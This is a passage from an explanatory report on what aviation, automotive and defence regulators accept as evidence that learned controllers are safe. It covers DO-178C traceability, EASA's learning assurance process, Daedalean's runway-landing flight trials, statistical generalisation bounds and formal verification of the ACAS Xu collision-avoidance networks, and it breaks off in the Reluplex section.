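# What aviation, automotive and defence regulators have accepted as evidence about learned controllers

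## How certification works and why learned controllers do not fit it

Certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether a machine is safe enough to use. Aircraft, cars and weapons all go through some form of it, and the manufacturer usually supplies the evidence for the authority to judge. For software, that evidence has long rested on traceability. Engineers write down what the software must do, write code that does it, and show which requirement each piece of code serves.

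Learned controllers do not fit this arrangement. A learned controller is a component that learns its behaviour from data and either steers a vehicle or weapon or supplies the perception that steering depends on. One example is a neural network that locates the runway in a camera image. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, so they cannot trace it line by line to requirements. Manufacturers have therefore offered regulators other evidence, such as training records, mathematical proofs and road tests. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, poses a harder version of the same problem because its makers cannot list in advance the tasks people will give it.

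### Who grants permission

Here, a regulator is a body that grants or refuses permission to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator for American civil aircraft. It certifies each new type of aircraft under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026), and airliners must also meet the airworthiness standards in Part 25. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same work for the EU. For each requirement, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the design meets it. The regulator decides whether to accept the method, and later whether the results are good enough. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, a manufacturer that adds AI to a certified aircraft must get the aircraft certified again.

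European car makers also need permission in advance. They apply to a national vehicle authority for type approval, which allows every unit built to the approved design on the road. The Dutch authority, the RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, according to its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*. A new kind of system can first be approved in a single country. The national authority then applies to the European Commission, the member states vote, and a majority in the responsible committee extends the approval to the whole Union.

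In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks them once they are in use and can order a recall. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. A learned controller may therefore be on sale without any regulator having accepted evidence about it, and the federal view of it may become clear only when an investigation begins.

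Armed forces approve their own aircraft. The FAA's authority covers civil aviation, so each American service runs its own airworthiness organisation, and in Britain the Military Aviation Authority regulates flying across the forces. The organisation that wants the aircraft and the one that clears it to fly therefore answer to the same department, which can accept risks to a test pilot that a civil regulator would not accept for passengers. In the US, autonomous weapons are also subject to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which calls for "rigorous" verification and "realistic" testing, according to the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*.

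### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has the most explicit rules on how much evidence is enough. Its central rule for airliner systems, section 25.1309, sets how likely a failure may be according to its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that explains how to comply, gives numerical probabilities for the classes of failure severity. The last column of the table below gives the corresponding design assurance level, aviation's grade for how much evidence a component needs.

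| Failure class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
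| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators started from a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. Checking the total over every hazard proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). The FAA circular states that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however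 improbable the failure.

Figures like these suit parts that wear out, such as pumps, because engineers can measure how often they fail. A software error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. Nobody can directly test whether such failures are as rare as these figures require. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

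The FAA circular states that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and allows development assurance instead. This is a disciplined engineering process meant to keep errors out, with more rigour where failure would do more harm. The design assurance level sets that rigour and depends on what the component does and which aircraft it is in, not on the technology it uses. The FAA roadmap suggests that for a small drone, level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

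### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

Applicants usually carry out development assurance for software by following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish in identical versions. Neither the FAA nor EASA makes it compulsory. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets an applicant propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

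An invented example shows the method. Suppose that an aircraft needs a warning when it flies too fast at low altitude. The software requirement reads: "Warn the crew when altitude is below 10,000 feet and airspeed is above 250 knots." Engineers break this into more detailed requirements, such as which sensor supplies the altitude and how often the software checks it. A programmer then writes the condition:

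`if (altitude < 10000 && speed > 250) warn();`

The records link this line and its requirement in both directions. Testers work from the requirement and do not need to look at the code. The warning must sound at 9,000 feet and 260 knots, and must stay silent at 9,000 feet and 240 knots and at 11,000 feet and 260 knots. These three tests show that each half of the condition can change the result by itself, as level A requires. Further tests check the boundaries.

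Next the engineers measure which parts of the code the tests ran, a check known as structural coverage. Suppose a programmer had left in a branch that silences the warning when the landing gear is down. No requirement mentions landing gear, so no test would target that branch, and the coverage measurement would show that it never ran. The engineers would then have to delete it or find the requirement that justifies it. Traceability therefore shows that the software does what its requirements specify, and also helps expose code that no requirement calls for.

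### Where the chain breaks

No one knows how to write rules for some jobs, such as keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline using camera images. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that does this after touchdown. A neural network estimates from the images how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and an autopilot steers using those estimates.

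An engineer can still set a top-level requirement, for example that the network must estimate the distance to within one metre. The engineer is then supposed to break that requirement into smaller ones that the code implements, but training produces thousands of numerical weights, or many more, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In the words of the FAA roadmap, "The lower-level requirements are the learned AI implementation". Conventional methods can still show that the onboard computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but not that the weights are the right ones.

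Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Measuring coverage would have caught the stray landing-gear branch, but if the runway network had learned to follow tyre marks instead of the painted line, there would be no unexecuted code to reveal the error. Failure mode analysis has a similar problem, because engineers must first name the ways a component can go wrong, and the FAA notes that a trained network's anomalous behaviour may not even be identifiable.

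A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019 with members from companies, authorities and universities, set out these problems in a "statement of concerns". SAE International issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, and EUROCAE issued the same report as ER-022. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) presents the report as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI in safety-critical systems. The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts machine-learning models with conventional software, which people design for others to read and audit and whose source code traces to functional requirements. A machine-learning model takes its design from data, and people cannot directly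 follow that design or trace it to the function it serves.

The statement of concerns goes beyond traceability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour, which the usual ways of checking software are poor at finding. A network's performance is also measured statistically, and engineers must somehow combine that measure with the fixed guarantees of the systems around it. The report concludes only that traditional methods are insufficient on their own, which leaves them in place for everything around the network.

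The law itself does not rule out learned controllers. Section 25.1309 requires systems to do their job and to fail safely, and it does not mention lines of code. The FAA expects such performance-based rules to be adequate for trained models, as they were when software first entered aircraft, and sees the gap in the guidance on how to comply. EASA and the FAA differ on how to fill that gap. EASA began with general guidance built around "learning assurance", its term for planned checks on the data and the training. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the industry's draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. That objection has some force, since a well-documented process can still produce a bad network. But DO-178C also relies largely on evidence about process,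 and regulators came to rely on such evidence because nobody could test finished software thoroughly enough.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

All of this assumes that the model stays the same after approval. The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", whose training ends before the model goes into service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing while it operates. A model trained on data from a fleet in service still counts as learned AI if the manufacturer retrains it on the ground and puts each new version through safety assurance before release. This slows updates, because the manufacturer can release new versions only as fast as it can assure them.

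The roadmap treats only frozen models as certifiable. The maker of a frozen model can complete the safety assurance during design, and the aircraft's ordinary in-service monitoring then takes over. If a model keeps learning, nobody has examined the version that will be flying next month, which may have learned something false or become worse at its task. The roadmap leaves such systems to research, gives them lower priority, and suggests that they may need new regulations with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

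"Certifiable" here means certifiable in principle. The same document says that existing software guidance is inadequate for trained models, and in 2024 it estimated that harmonised methods for the most critical ones were three to five years away, if research went well. Freezing a model also does not bring it within every emerging standard. The first issue of ARP6983, the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known correct answers, and only up to level C. The two bodies leave reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers by trial and reward, to a second issue, so a steering network trained that way falls outside the first even if its weights are frozen.

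### What counts as acceptance

Announcements in this field are easy to misread, so it helps to distinguish five statuses of acceptance, which describe how far a regulator has gone toward accepting a given kind of evidence.

Approval for service lets customers use the product in ordinary operation. An example is the RDW's type approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver assistance system under which the driver remains responsible. Permission for trials lets a developer operate under restrictions to learn. The FAA roadmap points to experimental aircraft, on which companies can fly AI without the assurance required for passenger service.

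An adopted rule is binding law. The FAA amended section 25.1309 in August 2024, and the new text binds the makers of new airliners whether or not a system contains a neural network, but it does not specify how to assure one. Guidance or a draft indicates what a regulator may accept, without binding anyone. ARP6983 is in this category. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. The runway study by Paul and colleagues is research only. It had FAA sponsorship and assumed a level A system, the most demanding grade, but it opens with a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy".

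Publishing guidance, funding research and approving a product are different acts, even when one agency does all three. EASA managed a two-year project, funded with EU research money, to find concrete means of compliance for machine learning. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the agency published the results, but in doing so it did not approve any aircraft or accept any method. Even guidance that is in force may not be legally binding, and the FAA circular on section 25.1309 states that its contents do not have the force of law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 EASA was still moving toward AI requirements for particular domains of aviation.

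Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA agreed in a project-specific "issue paper" on how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, take this as proof that machine learning can be certified under existing processes. The agreement goes further than general guidance because it commits the regulator to a method for an actual product. But an issue paper settles only the method, and the equipment still needs its own authorisation. The network is also a level D system that gives advice the pilot can ignore and does not control the aircraft.

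## Records of the data and the training process

Because learned models break the chain from requirements to code, EASA relies on documentation of how a model was developed. Under learning assurance, the developer traces the finished model back to the data used to develop it, and traces that data back to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. The agency's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, requires adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must also generalise, which means performing about as well on new inputs as on its training data, and it must be robust, so that a little camera noise, for example, does not cause errors.

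The method comes from two joint studies by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software around neural networks. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) recount the studies' history in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. The first study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. The second came out in May 2021 and used a system for spotting other aircraft.

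Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, which runs down from requirements through design to code and then up through tests at each level. The two studies added a second V to make a W. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed tests on the developer's computers, and the second ends with that model tested on the aircraft's hardware. The table follows the W, using EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* for the early steps and Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary for the later ones.

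| Step | What the developer does | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explains how each later step will work and how it fits with ordinary development assurance | Plan for learning assurance |
| Requirements | States what the model must do, how well and how safely | Requirements for the model, based on those of the larger system |
| Operational design domain | Sets the conditions the model must handle | List of parameters with their ranges |
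| Data management | Collects, labels and checks the data, then divides them into sets for training, validation and testing | Data quality requirements, and datasets with their origins and history |
| Training | Chooses a type of model and the measures of success, then trains it | Description of the training environment and settings, and the trained model |
| Verification of the trained model | Measures errors and robustness on data kept out of training | Test results, with a bound on the error to expect on new data |
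| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | List of the changes, with evidence that they did not degrade the model |
| Verification of the deployed model | Tests the converted model on that computer and inside the whole system | Test results on flight hardware, and an independent check of the data and the learning |

### The W in practice

Between September 2020 and September 2021, the FAA and Daedalean applied the W-shaped process to a landing aid for light aircraft. Nobody had yet used the process on a real system and then flown that system. Daedalean wrote up the project, so it was reporting on its own product and on a process it had helped to invent, though FAA staff watched the test flights from on board.

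The landing aid uses one forward-facing camera. A first neural network finds the runway in the image. A second network, the focus of the study, takes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's real width, which it takes from a database. A filter then smooths the result over time.

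Daedalean separated the requirements for conventional software from those for the network. For example, the software must run the network in less than five milliseconds, and the network must identify runways 0.3 to 2 nautical miles away in images with a brightness between 30 and 140. The operational design domain covered approach angles from 2.5 to 8 degrees, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 kilometres. In its guidance, EASA expects developers to start from the conditions in which the whole system operates and then add those that matter only to the model, such as blur from a vibrating camera.

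The labelled images, not these requirements, describe what a runway looks like. They therefore serve part of the purpose that detailed requirements serve under DO-178C, which is why the data must meet such demanding standards under learning assurance.

Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and over 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to mark the runway in each real image, or about 1,100 hours in total. Daedalean used about 85 per cent of the images for training and altered them slightly, for example by changing the brightness, to produce roughly 100 million training examples.

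The company kept every recording, label file and trained model in a store that allowed no changes or deletions. Each item had a digital fingerprint and listed the fingerprints of the items that went into it, so an engineer could trace a trained model back to the flight on which a given picture was taken. The annotation team delivered its labels in batches. The developers inspected a random sample and could accept or reject a whole batch but not alter it, because they might otherwise have corrected only the errors they happened to see and passed the rest.

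Such records make it possible to rebuild a model and find the images behind a mistake, but they do not show that the dataset is good enough. To test that, Daedalean divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, giving 1,000 boxes, and found that about 700 held at least one image. The empty boxes corresponded to dangerous situations where images are hard to collect, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. The company also lacked images of desert surroundings and of runways more than 50 metres wide, and it wanted more images taken in poor weather.

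The 70 per cent figure overstates coverage, because a single picture is enough to fill a box and the count leaves out weather, season and terrain. Dividing each of six parameters into ten intervals would make a million boxes. EASA also asks that data be representative, which means that conditions should appear in the data roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a stronger requirement than coverage and leave the full analysis to a later, production-level project.

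### The missing test set

EASA bases learning assurance on three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, so the chosen version tends to score better on it than on new data. They hold back the test set until the end to measure the final model's performance fairly. EASA expects strict separation for more critical functions but may allow some overlap for less critical ones.

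The runway project had no usable test set. Daedalean set some recordings aside but did not label them, saying that the system was still in its design phase and that a suitable test set would have cost too much. It instead used several validation sets of about 2,000 images each. One set held random frames that the camera might have taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so good results on it were almost certain. The most demanding set held approaches to runways that were absent from the training data, and the network's errors on it showed a clear bias. Daedalean attributed the results on the worst runway to a shortage of training data.

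A developer could fill in every row of the table and still have a network that misjudges an unfamiliar runway. But the process did reveal this weakness, because it required Daedalean to hold whole runways back from training. In a project seeking approval, the developer would then collect more data.

### What happened in the air

On 31 March 2021, an experimental Cessna 182 flew eighteen approaches in Florida over two flights while FAA staff watched the system's output. A pilot flew the aircraft throughout. On the first approach, to a runway in the training data, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. Daedalean assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres in the GPS data.

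The first flight included four approaches to a runway at Vero Beach that the network had never seen. Two went well. On the other two, the system detected several runways, including one parallel to the target, and could not identify the right one. Its uncertainty estimate rose so high that it gave no guidance. On approaches with deliberate sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds. This computer was weaker than the one planned for the product, so the flights could not complete the last step of the W, which is to verify the model on its final hardware.

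Between airports, the system briefly followed a river where two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. Daedalean had designed a detector to reject images unlike the training data, but it was unfinished and switched off for the flights. On one approach during the second flight, the system slightly underestimated its distance and height because the database listed the wrong runway width. More care with the training data would not have prevented this error. FAA pilots also reported that in the evening they could see the runway when the system did not detect it.

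Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The first claim is fair for a prototype, but the second is more useful because each of the failures above has a plausible cause and a remedy. Eighteen approaches provide very little evidence of how often other failures would occur, and a regulator would need a statistical argument to establish that.

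### What a million test images can prove

EASA's guidance asks the developer for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how far a model's performance on new data may fall short of its performance in tests. The simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that a network gives a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of all the images it will ever meet, and that a tester measures a fraction *p̂* on *n* independent images. For any margin *ε*, the inequality states:

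P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

To be 95 per cent confident, the tester sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the margin:

*ε* = √(ln 40 ÷ 2*n*)

With a million images, *ε* is about 0.00136, or 0.14 percentage points. A measured error rate of 1 per cent therefore means a true rate between 0.86 and 1.14 per cent. That range is precise by ordinary standards, and the inequality requires no assumptions about the network's internal workings.

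A test on a million images falls far short of showing that a network meets aviation's strictest limit, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Daedalean's camera takes six pictures a second, or 21,600 an hour. Even if the network made no mistakes on the test images, Hoeffding's inequality would still allow a true error rate of 0.14 per cent, or about 29 wrong pictures an hour. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. A sharper formula for a test with no errors gives an upper limit of about three wrong pictures per million, or about one every 15 hours.

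The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same approach are nearly identical. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labelling them would take 20 professional annotators about six weeks. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so 46 hours covers about 1,850 approaches. If each approach counts as one sample, Hoeffding's margin widens from 0.14 to about 3 percentage points. No bound of this type covers a change in conditions after the test, such as a new kind of runway marking.

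The bound in the runway study limits the network's average error on each of the six runway measurements, but an accident is more likely to come from a rare large error. Daedalean took the averages from the validation images and assumed, "optimistically", that a test set of a million images would give the same values. It left out one runway on which the errors were clearly biased. It also assumed that the errors follow a bell curve, although its own plots show that the fit is worst at the extremes, where the dangerous errors lie. The exercise shows how to do the calculation, but its numbers are not evidence that the system is safe.

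Some researchers instead derive bounds from the structure of the trained network, which could reduce the amount of test data needed, but these bounds are even weaker. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an image recognition network with a theoretically guaranteed accuracy of only about 5 per cent and a measured accuracy of 65 per cent.

### Why the network need not carry the whole burden

Engineers who build such systems reasonably reply that nobody proposes to fly on a network's raw output alone. In Daedalean's system, a filter compares each new estimate with a prediction based on the aircraft's recent motion, and gives less weight to estimates that the network marks as uncertain. A mistake must therefore persist over many pictures to do harm.

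How much this helps depends on whether the mistakes are independent. A standard filter assumes that they are, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that they may not be, because a difficulty in the surroundings, such as low sun, can last from one picture to the next.

A second protection is a monitor that uses other sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives dangerous guidance once in a thousand hours and the monitor misses one such case in a million. If the two fail independently, dangerous guidance gets through once in a billion hours. Testing can support a claim of one in a thousand hours, and a simple monitor can go through DO-178C in the normal way. Daedalean relies on this kind of design in its hazard analysis. It classes undetected wrong guidance in an autonomous landing as catastrophic and requires an independent cross-check to reduce the danger. EASA's guidance likewise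 has a separate part on reducing the risk that remains after learning assurance.

The reply is sound, but the training records are still needed, though for a different purpose. Somebody must still show that the network fails no more than once in a thousand hours, and that the conditions that make the network fail do not also make the monitor fail. Regulators also do not relax their demands on a network merely because it is part of a larger system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants the full rigour of the assurance level that the network's function calls for, and the FAA took the same position in its first project. In Daedalean's analysis, the landing guidance needed level C when it advised a pilot and level A when it landed the aircraft by itself.

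### From joint studies to a draft rule

EASA has been slow to turn the W into policy, and most of what it has published is still guidance. It released an early version of its first Concept Paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in April 2021 and the finished Issue 1 that December. The paper covered systems that assist a human. Issue 2, which supplies the first half of the table above, followed in March 2024 and added Level 2, in which people and AI share a task under human oversight. These levels describe how authority is divided between human and machine, and are separate from design assurance levels A to E.

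Issue 2 lists objectives and, for many of them, an "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA warns that the paper is not definitive guidance and does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to it in an individual project's Certification Review Item, the agency's counterpart of an FAA issue paper.

The anticipated methods were incomplete, and EASA looked to research to fill the gaps. The main effort was Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), the project mentioned in section 1. EASA lists its members as Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They worked on the problems that the runway project had run into: how to show that a model generalises, that its data are complete and representative, and that it is robust.

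EASA moved toward binding law on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It presents the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that comments were open for three months. The draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and builds on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reported that EASA considers the most significant change to be a single framework for all sectors of aviation.

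Each sector still has to work out what general specifications mean for an aircraft, a control tower or a drone, so EASA split the rulemaking into a general framework, with generic means of compliance and guidance, and changes to the rules of particular sectors. It planned a second notice for 2026. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific authorities that September, lists the first notice, NPA 2025-07, among the agency's recent work and does not mention a second. NPA 2025-07 remains a proposal, so learning assurance is not yet an adopted rule.

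On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA still labels it as proposed.

The addition of reinforcement learning matters particularly for controllers. In supervised learning, the developer can assemble and inspect the data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the controller produces its own data, usually in a simulator, and the data change as its behaviour changes. There may be no labelled images to check, so the developer would have to document the simulator, the reward and the situations the controller explored, and show that success in the simulator carries over to the aircraft.

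### The industry standard is late

Rules of this sort usually rely on an industry standard to explain how to comply, as EASA's software rules do with DO-178C. For machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE are developing that standard as ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. It also uses a W-shaped development process, and it groups a model with the software that prepares its inputs and outputs so that engineers can assure them as one unit. Developers must do more assurance work where a failure would have more serious consequences.

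The standard missed its June target, and EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for supporting material, including an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, is June 2027.

The delay matters to EASA because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's main worry about the standard was whether it would arrive in time to support the new rules. If the rules come first, each applicant will have to negotiate its own methods with the agency, which a common standard should prevent.

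### Two agencies, two kinds of evidence

The FAA has told companies which properties of a finished model it wants measured. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six, including how closely the outputs match the expected ones, how large the error is likely to be in use, how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The applicant turns these properties into requirements for its own system and then shows that the deployed model meets them.

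EASA asks for most of the same measurements as the FAA, but the agencies differ over how much weight to give a model's history relative to its measured performance. The runway project gives some support to each position. Results on unseen runways revealed more about the network than its well-kept archive did, which favours the FAA's emphasis on measured performance. But interpreting those results required the archive, because without a record of the training data nobody can tell whether a test uses runways the network has already seen.

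Some in industry think even this is more than the problem requires. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes a 2025 conference panel on which Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace argued that there is no need to reinvent assurance. Ford said engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, stressed how hard it is to prove that the training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet.

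The difference between their products may explain the disagreement. Collins's network replaces a slower conventional calculation of the best cruising altitude, so engineers can also work out the right answer without the network. They have no equivalent calculation for a network that detects obstacles. Ford's argument is strongest for functions that engineers could already specify without machine learning, which are also the functions where learning assurance matters least.

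Research for the FAA points toward more AI-specific rules than Ford wants. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June, reports on work done between September 2021 and September 2024, more than a year before EASA issued its draft rule. It evaluates current verification methods and explores new ones. It finds continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence, and a need for better ways to manage the uncertainty in models. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. This goes further than the FAA's own roadmap, which prefers existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

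The FAA is also sponsoring alternatives to a fixed list of process steps. In the runway-alignment study, Paul and colleagues use Overarching Properties, an approach based on an argument about the finished product.

### What has been certified

No public record shows that a civil regulator has given final approval to an aircraft function that uses a trained neural network. In November 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reported in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft carried no AI components. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 account of its work describes guidance, a draft rule and research, but names no approved product.

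Collins's level D cruising-altitude network has come closest. The company began with a white paper on the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. EASA's W-shaped process would produce much the same records, although the FAA had not prescribed it. Ford said that Collins worked with the FAA for over a year to test the path to certification, since the function itself was not new. The method they agreed on applies to equipment under several FAA technical standards.

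Daedalean's landing aid reached flight trials. Joby has demonstrated an aircraft that taxis by itself and stops for an unexpected object, and it uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. Such demonstrations do not require the regulator to accept the training records as proof of safety. EASA will not at first accept those records as proof for the most critical functions, because it is limiting applications to those in which the trained component is below assurance levels A and B. This excludes the autonomous version of Daedalean's system, whose landing guidance would need level A.

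## Mathematical proofs about the controller

A network can pass a million tests and still fail on the next input. A proof can rule that out, provided that the input lies inside a region the engineer has described in advance. The engineer also describes a set of acceptable outputs. For a network *f*, an input region *X* and an acceptable set *Y*, the claim to prove is:

*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* ∈ *X*

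A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. If it finds one, the engineer has a specific input on which the network breaks the requirement. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, even though there are infinitely many. It may also run out of time before reaching either result.

### A network small enough to check by hand

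Suppose that a tiny network receives an aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1 metres. It returns the size of the steering correction, *y*, in degrees. It has two hidden neurons of the common type called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The engineer wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest values each neuron can take. Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which is impossible because the aircraft would have to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at the same time.

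Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x* is zero or more, then *h*₂ is zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *h*₁ is zero and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. Each case is easy because the network reduces to a linear formula once we know which neurons are on.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A verifier can skip most of these combinations, because many are impossible and good bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off throughout the region. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

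### How a collision-avoidance table became a network

The best-known test of these methods comes from collision avoidance. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA has led development of a successor, ACAS X, whose advice comes from an optimisation.

Its developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next positions of the aircraft depend on their present state, the advice and chance. They penalise collisions heavily and unnecessary alerts lightly. A computer then scores every piece of advice in every state and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advice with the best score. Building the table involves no training on data, and an engineer can read any entry in it.

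The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also tell the aircraft to turn. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table for these turns with seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. With 120 million states and five scores for each, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the developers had reduced it by a factor of 180. The scores would have to take up less than about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified flight computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

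Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, which needed only 2.4 megabytes, to reproduce the scores. Ordinary training keeps the average error small, but it can still reverse the order of two options whose scores are close. The team added a heavier penalty for errors that made the best option look worse or another option look better. With this penalty, the network gave the same advice as the table 90 to 94 per cent of the time when the table called for a turn, up from 72 to 74 per cent.

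In millions of simulated encounters, the network beat the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and did slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoothing between the table's grid points. So the network is not always wrong when it disagrees with the table. But evidence about the table does not automatically apply to the network, because compressing the table loses information, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

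### What Reluplex proved in 2017

The developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to speed up the calculation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and handles one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that a network had no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

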